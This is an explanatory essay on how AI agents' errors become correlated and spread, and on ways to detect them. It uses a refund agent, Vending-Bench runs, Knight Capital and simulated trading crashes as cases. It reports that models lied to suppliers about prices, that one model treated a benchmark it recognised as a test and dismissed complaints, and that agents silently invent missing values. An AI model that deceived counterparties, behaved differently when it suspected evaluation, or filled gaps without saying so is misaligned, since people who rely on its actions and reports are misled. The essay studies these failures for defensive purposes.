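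Many of the later conclusions would have been reasonable if the earlier ones had been true. A closed business should not have to pay fees, so a new charge looks suspicious. The agent could have taken the fee as a sign that the business was still open, but because it was sure the business had closed, it took the fee as evidence of a crime.

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries and then failed in different ways. OpenAI's o3-mini later wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not execute, for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed but eventually recovered by correcting its original mistake. It reread a delivery email, found that the email had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine, and tried again.

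A full context does not explain these failures by itself. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its context filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its context did. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse.

### How current models run the business

The leading models of 2026 no longer show this kind of decline. *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, simulates a full year and adds late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, though an average over a handful of runs can hide a rare collapse. The models still have plenty of room to improve. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human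 strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

The misconduct that Andon Labs now describes is mostly deliberate. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. To separate lies from confabulations, Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. It explains that "models misremember prices all the time". Newer models evidently still make this kind of error, but it seldom ruins the business.

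A single belief can also affect a whole run without causing a collapse. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays an Andon Labs post about Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th on a benchmark it recognised. The model recalled details from the original paper, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions, and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. Its suspicion was correct and rested on what it remembered of the paper, so this was not confabulation. But a refund agent that made the same assumption in real service could dismiss genuine complaints for as long as it held that assumption.

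## From one wrong action to thousands

A false belief that stays within a single refund run costs the retailer about $80. But the agent makes 144,000 refunds a day, so the total loss depends on how many runs go wrong and whether they go wrong together.

Suppose first that 0.1% of refunds are wrong and that the errors are independent, so one wrong refund does not make another more or less likely. On an average day the agent makes 144 wrong refunds, which cost $11,520. The standard deviation is about 12 refunds, so on roughly 95% of days the number lies between 120 and 168. The loss varies little enough that the retailer can budget for it, much as shops do for theft.

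Now suppose that the retailer's engineers rename the field that holds the order number for purchases made through partner shops, which account for 5% of refund requests. The agent's lookup tool still asks for the old field and gets a blank. Each time, the agent fills the gap by matching the surname, and it refunds the wrong order. This is a common-cause error: one fault that produces the same wrong action in many cases at once. The cost is

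loss = rate × share affected × detection delay × loss per case

The detection delay is the time from the first wrong action until somebody or something stops the agent. At 100 refunds a minute with 5% affected, the agent makes five wrong refunds a minute, at $80 each:

| Detection delay | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 25 | $2,000 |
| 1 hour | 300 | $24,000 |
| 6 hours | 1,800 | $144,000 |
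| 8 days | 57,600 | $4,608,000 |

The last row is plausible, because the trading agent AllPath's unwanted rules stayed in force for a median of eight days before its operator removed them.

A low average error rate does not reveal which kind of error a system makes. If the renamed field causes trouble on one day in 50 and the fault lasts all day, the agent makes 7,200 wrong refunds on that day and none on the other 49. That also averages 144 a day. The difference appears in the standard deviation of the daily count:

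standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

Here *n* is the number of refunds a day, *p* is the average error rate, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in any two refunds on the same day. With no correlation, the standard deviation is 12. A correlation of 0.001 raises it to 144, because the correlation applies between each refund and the 143,999 others that day. In the all-day fault example, the correlation is about 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 1,000.

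### Why testing can miss the fault

A careful retailer would test the agent before launch, but a perfect test result proves less than it seems to. If each test case independently goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 flawless test refunds, the retailer can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 0.1%, which still allows up to 144 wrong refunds a day. It would need 30,000 flawless test refunds to lower that limit to about 14 a day.

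*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) applies this kind of limit to a group of 52 models. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the paper calculates that every model could still fail on up to about 3% of such questions. On a set of mathematics problems, every model tested failed on the same 5.2%.

The 3/*n* limit also applies only to the conditions the test covered. Before the engineers rename the field, no test case contains the new blank, so even 3 million cases would not reveal how the agent responds to it. After the change, 60 randomly chosen cases would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected refund. A small test after every change therefore protects better against this kind of fault than a much larger test before launch. The cases must also be independent. Running 30 orders a hundred times each produces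 3,000 results but covers only 30 orders.

### Knight Capital

Conventional software has already caused a disaster of this kind. On August 1, 2012, an error in the order system of Knight Capital, an American broker, lasted 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

Knight's order router took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had bought or sold the full amount. According to Feldman's summary of the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight changed the router's code, but a technician did not copy the new version to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The old code originally counted the child orders and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight had since moved the counting feature and never retested the old code without it.

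The fault did no harm until orders eligible for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange triggered it, according to the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The router then could not detect when it had completed an order, so it kept trading.

In an October 2013 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the router had turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. According to the order, as quoted by Courthouse News, Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them.

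Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute during the error. If the loss had grown evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. The error pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) fined Knight for inadequate safeguards, but the fine was small compared with the loss.

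Much of this could happen to the refund agent. A hidden fault may do nothing until a new kind of request arrives. An agent that does not keep track of its completed refunds could pay the same customer repeatedly, much as the router kept filling completed orders. In both systems, the damage continues until something outside the faulty part stops it.

Knight's code was deterministic, so engineers could reproduce the fault by giving it the same orders. A language model that receives a blank order number, by contrast, might pay a stranger in one run, invent a number in another and ask for help in a third. Investigators may take these for unrelated errors, which would lengthen the detection delay. But an agent that asks for help in even a few runs gives an early warning, whereas Knight's router had no way to report anything unusual.

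Language models are also much slower than Knight's router. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, took more than 240 seconds per decision. Conventional trading algorithms typically take less than a tenth of a second. A refund agent that took only 30 seconds per case would still need 50 copies running at once to make 100 refunds a minute, so its speed would come from the number of copies.

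### Errors that different models share

Copies of an agent share a model, instructions, tools and often a memory. Fifty copies are therefore more like one clerk working fifty times as fast than like fifty clerks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when agents share a base model or prompts, their errors can become correlated, and their agreement is then no longer good evidence that they are right.

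Using different models reduces this problem less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
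| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Two models with no publicly known connection, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

The random baseline probably makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would often choose the same ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also points out that models may appear to share an error because the question is flawed. But whatever its cause, the overlap creates the same trouble for a business that relies on several models.

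Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About one applicant in five got no interview, compared with fewer than one in 300 if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of these applicants may have been rejected correctly because they suited the job badly, but an applicant wrongly rejected by one firm's model would often have been rejected by the next firm too.

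Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

share that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two retailers use different agents, and each agent accepts 10% of the false stories customers tell to get refunds. If the errors are independent, both agents accept 1% of the stories. If the errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%. A dishonest customer whose story worked at the first retailer would then succeed at the second 42% of the time, instead of 10%.

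The 0.36 correlation is the average Gorbett and colleagues found for models of the same family, such as different versions from one developer. They tested 15 models with freely available weights and read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity rather than its written answer. For models of different families, the average was 0.26, which would reduce the joint acceptance rate in the example to 3.3%. Halving both agents' error rates would reduce it to 2.0%, even with a correlation of 0.36.

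In the actual data, mixing families made almost no difference. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one reading of the models' judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. A model from another family may err more independently but also more often. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that the number of providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is. These studies cover answers and judgements, so agents' actions may be correlated to a different degree.

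Human programmers and AI agents both make shared errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. When Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, they also found many shared failures.

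Some philosophers doubt that it is so bad for everyone to use the same system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that combining the algorithms that firms would otherwise use separately can produce a single "ensemble" that performs at least as well as the originals and often better. This is a good reply to the claim that a shared system must be less accurate, but a weaker one to the worry about sudden faults, because a bad update to the ensemble would reach every firm that uses it at the same time.

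### When agents react to one another

In a market, the actions of one system can also trigger those of others. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9%, a loss of nearly $1 trillion in value, and recovered within the hour. A large sell program pushed prices down, the market became less able to absorb further sales, and other algorithms reacted to the fall. Unlike Knight's loss, which came from a defect in one firm's software, a crash like this can happen even if every program does what its designers intended.

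Wang and Saxena examined whether trading agents based on language models could cause or worsen such a crash. They first reviewed 15 academic designs. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven of the designs have published code, and none of them enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes, and a bank that used one might add its own limits.

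They then asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to trade a holding of 300 shares in 108 market situations. Half the situations included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. Luna sold in 77% of these cases and the other two in all of them, nearly always selling the whole holding. The models differed more when there was no report. Luna never sold because of a price fall alone, whereas DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and its holding was already losing money.

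The researchers also showed the models real hoaxes. In 2000, a fake press release cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. All three models sold after reading it. In 2013, hackers posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account. Luna almost always held its shares and replied that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, and it often identified the hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently remembered the hoax rather than judged whether the report was credible, which would not help it with a new hoax.

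Wang and Saxena put the measured decisions into a simulated market for one stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds. They counted a price fall of at least 5% within the hour as a flash crash. The fake investigation report caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300. Together, the agents held fewer shares than the market could have absorbed over ten minutes, but they all sold everything within four minutes.

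The next table gives the average deepest price fall with 400 agents of each kind. The "moderate sale" and "large sale" were selling programs run by other traders, and the large one imitated the 2010 crash.

| Event | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake report | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Moderate sale | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Large sale | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

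Mixing the three models did not prevent the crash after the fake report, because all three sold in response. After the large sale, however, the price fell 12.8%, less than with DeepSeek alone, because Luna agents ignored the falling price. Diversity helps when the models respond differently, and the table shows that this depends on the event.

The timing of the orders mattered even more. When agents acted on separate schedules, each making a decision every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs after the fake report, but 600 agents crashed it in 97%. The market was also thin, and sales of about $12 million over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run.

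The simulated version of US exchanges' trading pause never started after the fake report, because the price fell gradually enough to stay within the pause's moving limits. Nearly all of the agents' effect disappeared when ordinary code froze new orders after a sharp fall and a rule halted any agent that had lost too much. But when the rule sold an agent's shares instead of just halting the agent, it turned 400 of 450 price shocks into collapses of more than half, because each round of sales pushed more agents over their loss limits.

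Many copies of a refund agent can receive the same false input and act on it within minutes, as in the first stage of this spiral. They can't set off the full spiral because they don't affect one another through a market price.

### What financial authorities and other studies suggest

Central banks are taking the risk seriously, though much of the discussion is based on models and arguments rather than actual events. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown.

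Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Uthemann of the Bank of Canada explain how this might happen in an article published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Many banks buy AI from the same few vendors, and these systems train on overlapping data and pursue similar goals. Each system also monitors the others' trades and may treat a rival's sale as confirmation that something is wrong. Danielsson and Uthemann expect calmer markets on ordinary days but more frequent and severe extremes, with crises unfolding in minutes or hours instead of days. These are their own views, not the Bank of Canada's, and they present no new measurements.

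At a May 2026 conference panel, transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the investor and researcher Paul Kedrosky described a simulation in which adaptive AI systems needed only about 6% of a market to synchronise it and cause a series of crises. He called the work purely experimental and gave few details, so the threshold is best treated as a conjecture. The economist Thierry Foucault reported that in experiments with self-learning pricing algorithms, it was easy to describe how the algorithms worked but very hard to predict what prices they would settle on. This makes it hard for regulators to foresee the effect of a new rule.

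One study found language models steadier than a simpler kind of AI. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik describes an experiment in which agents invested in a mutual fund could withdraw early or stay. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a cost, so staying becomes less attractive if others leave. Some agents used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action pays best. The others were language models that read a description of the situation and reasoned about it.

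The Q-learning agents withdrew too often, especially under uncertainty, and tended to withdraw together. They learned from occasional zero returns to treat staying as a bad choice even when it was not. The language models made decisions closer to those recommended in economic theory. They also made different choices from one another in identical situations, which made the group less predictable but prevented them from all withdrawing at once.

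These results are compatible with Wang and Saxena's because the language models in the fund game received an accurate description of their situation, while those in the trading experiment received a false report. Language models may reason more sensibly than simpler algorithms from the same facts and still all act wrongly when they receive false information. Kazinnik's comparison also doesn't show how either kind of agent would compare with human investors.

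### Comparison with people

People can also act on AI's mistakes, but they sometimes act slowly enough to catch them. Lillis and Cohen (September 2026) disclosed such a case in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

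Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how the error arose. An analyst at the US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made the conclusion look like conventional analysis.

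Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". The account relies on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misread real evidence.

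Several people had a chance to stop this error because the operation took time to prepare. They nearly failed because the report passed through the military and nobody checked its basis until late. A refund gives people no such time to intervene. If detection takes five minutes, the agent in the earlier example has already made 25 wrong refunds.

The agent may still be the better choice, because people make mistakes too. Suppose clerks would get 1% of refunds wrong and the agent 0.1%. In a 30-day month, the clerks would make 43,200 wrong refunds and the agent 4,320. If one common-cause fault affected 5% of the agent's cases for six hours, its total would rise to 6,120, still far below the clerks' total. The fault would have to last about 5.4 days before the agent did worse than the clerks.

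The answer depends heavily on the clerks' error rate. If they got only 0.2% of refunds wrong, the agent would lose its advantage after a fault of about 14 hours. A retailer should therefore measure its clerks' error rate on the same kinds of cases. It should also consider how much it can afford to lose at once. Knight might have survived comfortably if it had lost its $460 million through small mistakes over many years.

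The faulty field might mislead the clerks too, since a blank order number is as much of a problem for them as for the agent. The comparison so far has also assumed that it would not. But the clerks might tell someone. If they mentioned the blank field to a supervisor in one case out of ten, then with five affected cases a minute, the first report would come after about two minutes on average. An agent that asked for help just as often would raise the alarm equally fast if somebody read its messages, but an agent that always filled in the blank itself would never raise it.

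## Checking a claim before acting on it

If an agent fills in a blank order number without telling anyone, the retailer can avoid the loss only by checking the number before the payment goes out. The retailer can look for signs that the model is guessing, compare the number with its own records, or have a second model review the case. All of these checks miss some invented facts, and most also flag some correct refunds.

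### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing often gives different answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used this variation to define a measure called semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). The method needs only the question and repeated access to the model.

It samples several answers, ten in the main experiments, and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group when the question asks for the capital of France. A language model makes these comparisons. The final step computes the entropy over the groups:

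*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is each group's share of the probability. If the provider does not reveal the model's probabilities, each group's share of the answers works about as well.

Suppose the refund agent's lookup returns a blank, and the harness asks the model for the order number ten times. Four answers are 48213, three are 48231, two are 48312 and one is 84213. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy *H*, using natural logarithms, is 1.28. Ten different numbers would give the maximum of 2.30. A harness that refused payments when *H* was above, say, 0.5 would stop this refund.

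Suppose the model instead copies a sample order number from its instructions all ten times. The answers form one group with a share of 1, and because log 1 is 0, *H* is 0. Reading the correct number from the database all ten times would also give 0, because the formula uses only how the answers are distributed and doesn't check whether they are true.

The original experiments covered 30 combinations of question sets and models from 2023. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and the best alternative averaged 0.70. Some false alarms came from how the method grouped answers by meaning. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers when a model gave both for the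 launch of a television service.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They sampled 15 further answers to each question and separated errors that the model repeated every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is no better than guessing. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. If that trend continues, semantic entropy will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

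Applying the method to actions requires a different test of whether two outputs are the same. The test must ignore differences in the wording of a payment request's note but detect a one-digit difference in its order number. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) calculates entropy over an agent's 17 possible actions, 16 tool calls and a reply, and cautions that low entropy does not show that the agent is behaving correctly. A refund agent that was certain to call the payment tool would score near zero, whatever order number it wrote.

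Asking the agent how confident it is would be easier but unreliable, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. In runs of up to 50 steps by four models, stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

### Reading the model's internal activity

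A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as it writes a tool call and estimates whether the call is wrong. It learns from examples already labelled right or wrong. The retailer could not build a probe for a closed model without the provider's help, because it would need access to those activations.

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on three models that made calculator and finance calls. The probes classified 73% to 86% of calls correctly. Comparing three sampled calls was more accurate, at 94% to 95%. Nearly every call the comparison flagged was wrong, but it missed 21% to 56% of the wrong calls. The probes' main advantage is speed, since they don't require running the model again.

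*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, covered 18 models with freely available weights. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and they worked best in the middle and later layers of large models. They could detect a plausible but wrong value in a call, which a check of the call's format would miss. But a probe set to catch 90% of errors also flagged about 34% of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50–60% in models with about 8 billion. Probes trained on one collection of tool calls and tested on another had an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.75 at best. A retailer would therefore have to train the probe on its own refunds and test it again whenever its tools changed.

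Repeated errors are harder for probes too. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on varying ones. Adding a probe that read a second model's activity as it processed the same answer raised the range for repeated errors to 0.81 to 0.93, because models seldom repeated each other's errors. A large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which one Qwen model always gave the same wrong answer.

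That may not conflict with the 60% overlap that Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard, because their questions were multiple-choice, with only a few wrong answers available, and they counted only questions that both models got wrong. Models have more room to differ on a free-form answer, such as an order number, than on a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a customer's story is believable.

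### Checking the record

The retailer can check an order number against its database, so it does not have to infer from the model's behaviour whether the number is right. Before each payment, ordinary code can look up the order and block the payment unless the order exists, belongs to this customer, has no earlier refund and cost at least the amount requested. This check works equally well whether or not the model's answers vary.

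Checking only that a record exists is not enough, because it may be the wrong record. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) gives an example from a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. The archive numbered its 17,807 documents and its page scans separately, and all but two of the document numbers also belonged to scans of other items. If an agent used a document number to request a scan, the system returned a success code and an unrelated scan. One agent cited the wrong item this way in real use.

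The success code described only the form of the reply. Gurram built a validator that also tests the content. It checks whether the agent ran the right tools, used the right values, and left the system in the right state, and whether the correct tool results support each value in the answer. On 306 runs by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a crude comparison of wording accepted 63.4% of the answers, while the validator accepted 5.6%.

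Checks like these can be wrong too. Gurram found that in 360 of 945 tasks, the stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the request the agent had received. The retailer's database may also be out of date. It may also change between the check and the payment, so the check should come immediately before the payment. Even so, checking the system directly is usually more accurate than relying on a model's assessment of it. In *OpenComputer* (2026), code that read an application's exact state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a model given the agent's steps and screenshots.

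If an agent collects a fact during a task and there is no existing record to check it against, the harness can require a source. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the harness issues a signed receipt for every tool call, listing its inputs and outputs. The model cannot forge a receipt because it has no access to the signing key. The model labels each claim as, for example, a direct tool result, an inference or a report that nothing was found, categories that Basu adapted from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. Code then checks the claims against the receipts.

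Basu reports that this check caught 91% of invented claims and wrongly flagged 4% of clean responses, with a delay of about 12 milliseconds. The catch rate is probably overstated. The test contained equal numbers of six kinds of invention, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is about 87%. The check did best on references to tool calls that never happened (94%) and less well on inferences presented as facts (82%). Basu also inserted the false claims into the test, and those that agents produce on their own may be subtler.

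The refund harness could store a receipt's identifier with every fact in the agent's notes and summaries, so that compaction doesn't remove the source. But a receipt cannot show that the agent looked up the right customer, that the database was correct or that the agent reasoned well from the result.

A tool's reply can also be accurate but incomplete. One search tool in the archive reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched, because it fetched at most 20. Jeffries gave three models the same results, with wording that was either like the original or stated what was missing. The second wording reduced unsupported claims about totals from 62% of answers to none, and claims about how much text the tool had searched from 100% to 8%.

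Labelling the identifiers hardly helped, and the models still presented document numbers as scan numbers in 94% of answers. So the retailer should not rely on labels to keep customer and order numbers apart. It could give them different formats, so that code rejects a customer number in an order field.

### A second model as judge

A second model can check claims that have no simple record to compare against, such as whether a customer's explanation fits the refund policy, but its verdict can be no more reliable than the evidence it is given. Jeffries asked two models from other companies to judge each of 46 false answers that agents had based on incomplete tool replies. The table gives the share of verdicts that accepted the false answer.

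| Question to the judge | Judge saw only the tool's reply | Judge also saw the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Judges who saw only the tool's reply had the same misleading information as the agents. The judges rejected every false answer only when they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. These were selected cases, so this result does not show that well-informed judges are always right.

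*trajectory-judge* (2026) tests judges on a simulated refund agent whose payment tool, like a real one, will refund an order even if nobody has checked that it is eligible. A judge that sees only the customer's request and the agent's reply cannot detect a skipped check or an out-of-date amount. A full record of the agent's steps gives the judge more evidence but can also mislead it. Advani found that judges treated longer, more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing.

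Independent evidence has to come from a source the agent did not write or select. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge that gathers evidence through its own checks. It might open a file or query the system, use the result to decide what to check next, and base its verdict on the findings. To check claims about refunds, such a judge would need its own read-only access to the order database and the payment service.

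Without such evidence, the judge may make the same mistake as the agent. Gorbett and colleagues expose some errors by pairing each claim with its opposite. If a judge accepts both "this order belongs to the customer" and "this order does not belong to the customer", it must be wrong about one of them. The test misses a judge that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, just as semantic entropy misses a false answer that a model gives consistently.

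Model judges do particularly badly on long runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, using only what the agent knew at that point. The researchers then asked six leading models whether each run contained a mistake and, if so, where the first one was.

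The best model judges found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of the failed programming runs and 32.3% of the failed computer-use runs. Accepting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best results to 49% and 54%. On the science runs, which averaged only 10 steps, the best judge found 63%. A judge would therefore probably do better on a five-step refund than on a 40-step dispute.

The judges found it easier to decide whether a run had failed, but they differed in whether they tended to miss failures or to flag successful runs. These figures cover 600 programming runs, about half of which had failed. The rates of wrongly flagged runs are calculated from the published results.

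| Judge | Failed runs caught | Correct runs wrongly flagged | First mistake found exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 7% |

Rahman and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Scout, on the human labels. Most steps in a run are correct, so a judge can score well by approving everything. They therefore multiplied Scout's accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on mistakes, so that approving every step of a failed run scored zero on that part of the reward. Scout located the first mistake in a run more accurately than the larger models did. When it chose the best of several attempts at each task, success on a set of computer-terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. A retailer can't make several attempts at a customer payment, but it could have an agent draft several requests and execute only one.

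The study also suggests that clear feedback may matter more than an agent's ability to notice its own mistakes. Programming agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues treat this comparison as tentative because the samples were small. The comparison fits the case for a database check, which can expose a refund agent's wrong order number as clearly as a failed test exposes faulty code.

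### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that 144 of the day's 144,000 refunds are wrong, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 2% of correct refunds. It flags about 115 wrong refunds and 2,877 correct ones. The clerks receive about 2,990 alarms, only one in 26 of which is real, and 29 wrong refunds get through. In general,

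share of alarms that are real = *dw* / (*dw* + *f*(1 − *w*))

Here *w* is the share of refunds that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong refunds the detector catches, and *f* is the share of correct refunds it flags. When *w* is tiny, *f* largely determines the workload. Raising *d* from 80% to 100% would catch 29 more wrong refunds, while halving *f* would remove more than 1,400 false alarms.

The next table applies some of the measured rates to the same day:

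| Detector | Alarms | Real | Wrong refunds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2,990 | 115 | 29 |
| Signed receipts | 5,900 | 131 | 13 |
| Probe on a 70-billion-parameter model | 49,000 | 130 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 24,500 | 46 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 79,000 | 118 | 26 |

These rates show that a detector can look good in a paper and still be unusable at this volume. They are not forecasts for refunds, because they come from other tasks, many of them harder.

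Checking the alarms can also cost more than the errors they prevent. If each alarm takes $4 of a clerk's time, the example detector costs about $12,000 a day and prevents at most $9,200 in wrong refunds. It would break even if it flagged only about 1.5% of correct refunds. If each refund were $8,000, it would save far more than it costs.

A second detector could screen the first one's alarms. With the same rates and independent errors, it would reduce the 2,990 alarms to about 150, of which 92 would be real, but the two together would miss 52 wrong refunds. If both detectors are language models, their errors are unlikely to be independent, so the second would remove fewer false alarms. The retailer would do better to run the database checks on every refund, since they take little computation and rarely stop a correct one, and keep the other detectors for claims that can't be checked against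 a record.

### How alarms affect reviewers

Checking 2,990 alarms a day at half a minute each takes about 25 hours of work. Four clerks could manage that, but it is much less certain that they would notice the 115 real alarms.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most requests are probably safe, so this does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

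Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was announcing that the classifier would replace most of these requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this test, so the 89% does not show how many false alarms it would raise. Still, the drop during a session should concern any retailer with a long queue. If the clerks caught real alarms at the testers' average rate, they would stop about 16 of the 115, but only about 6 at the testers' rate after 50 requests.

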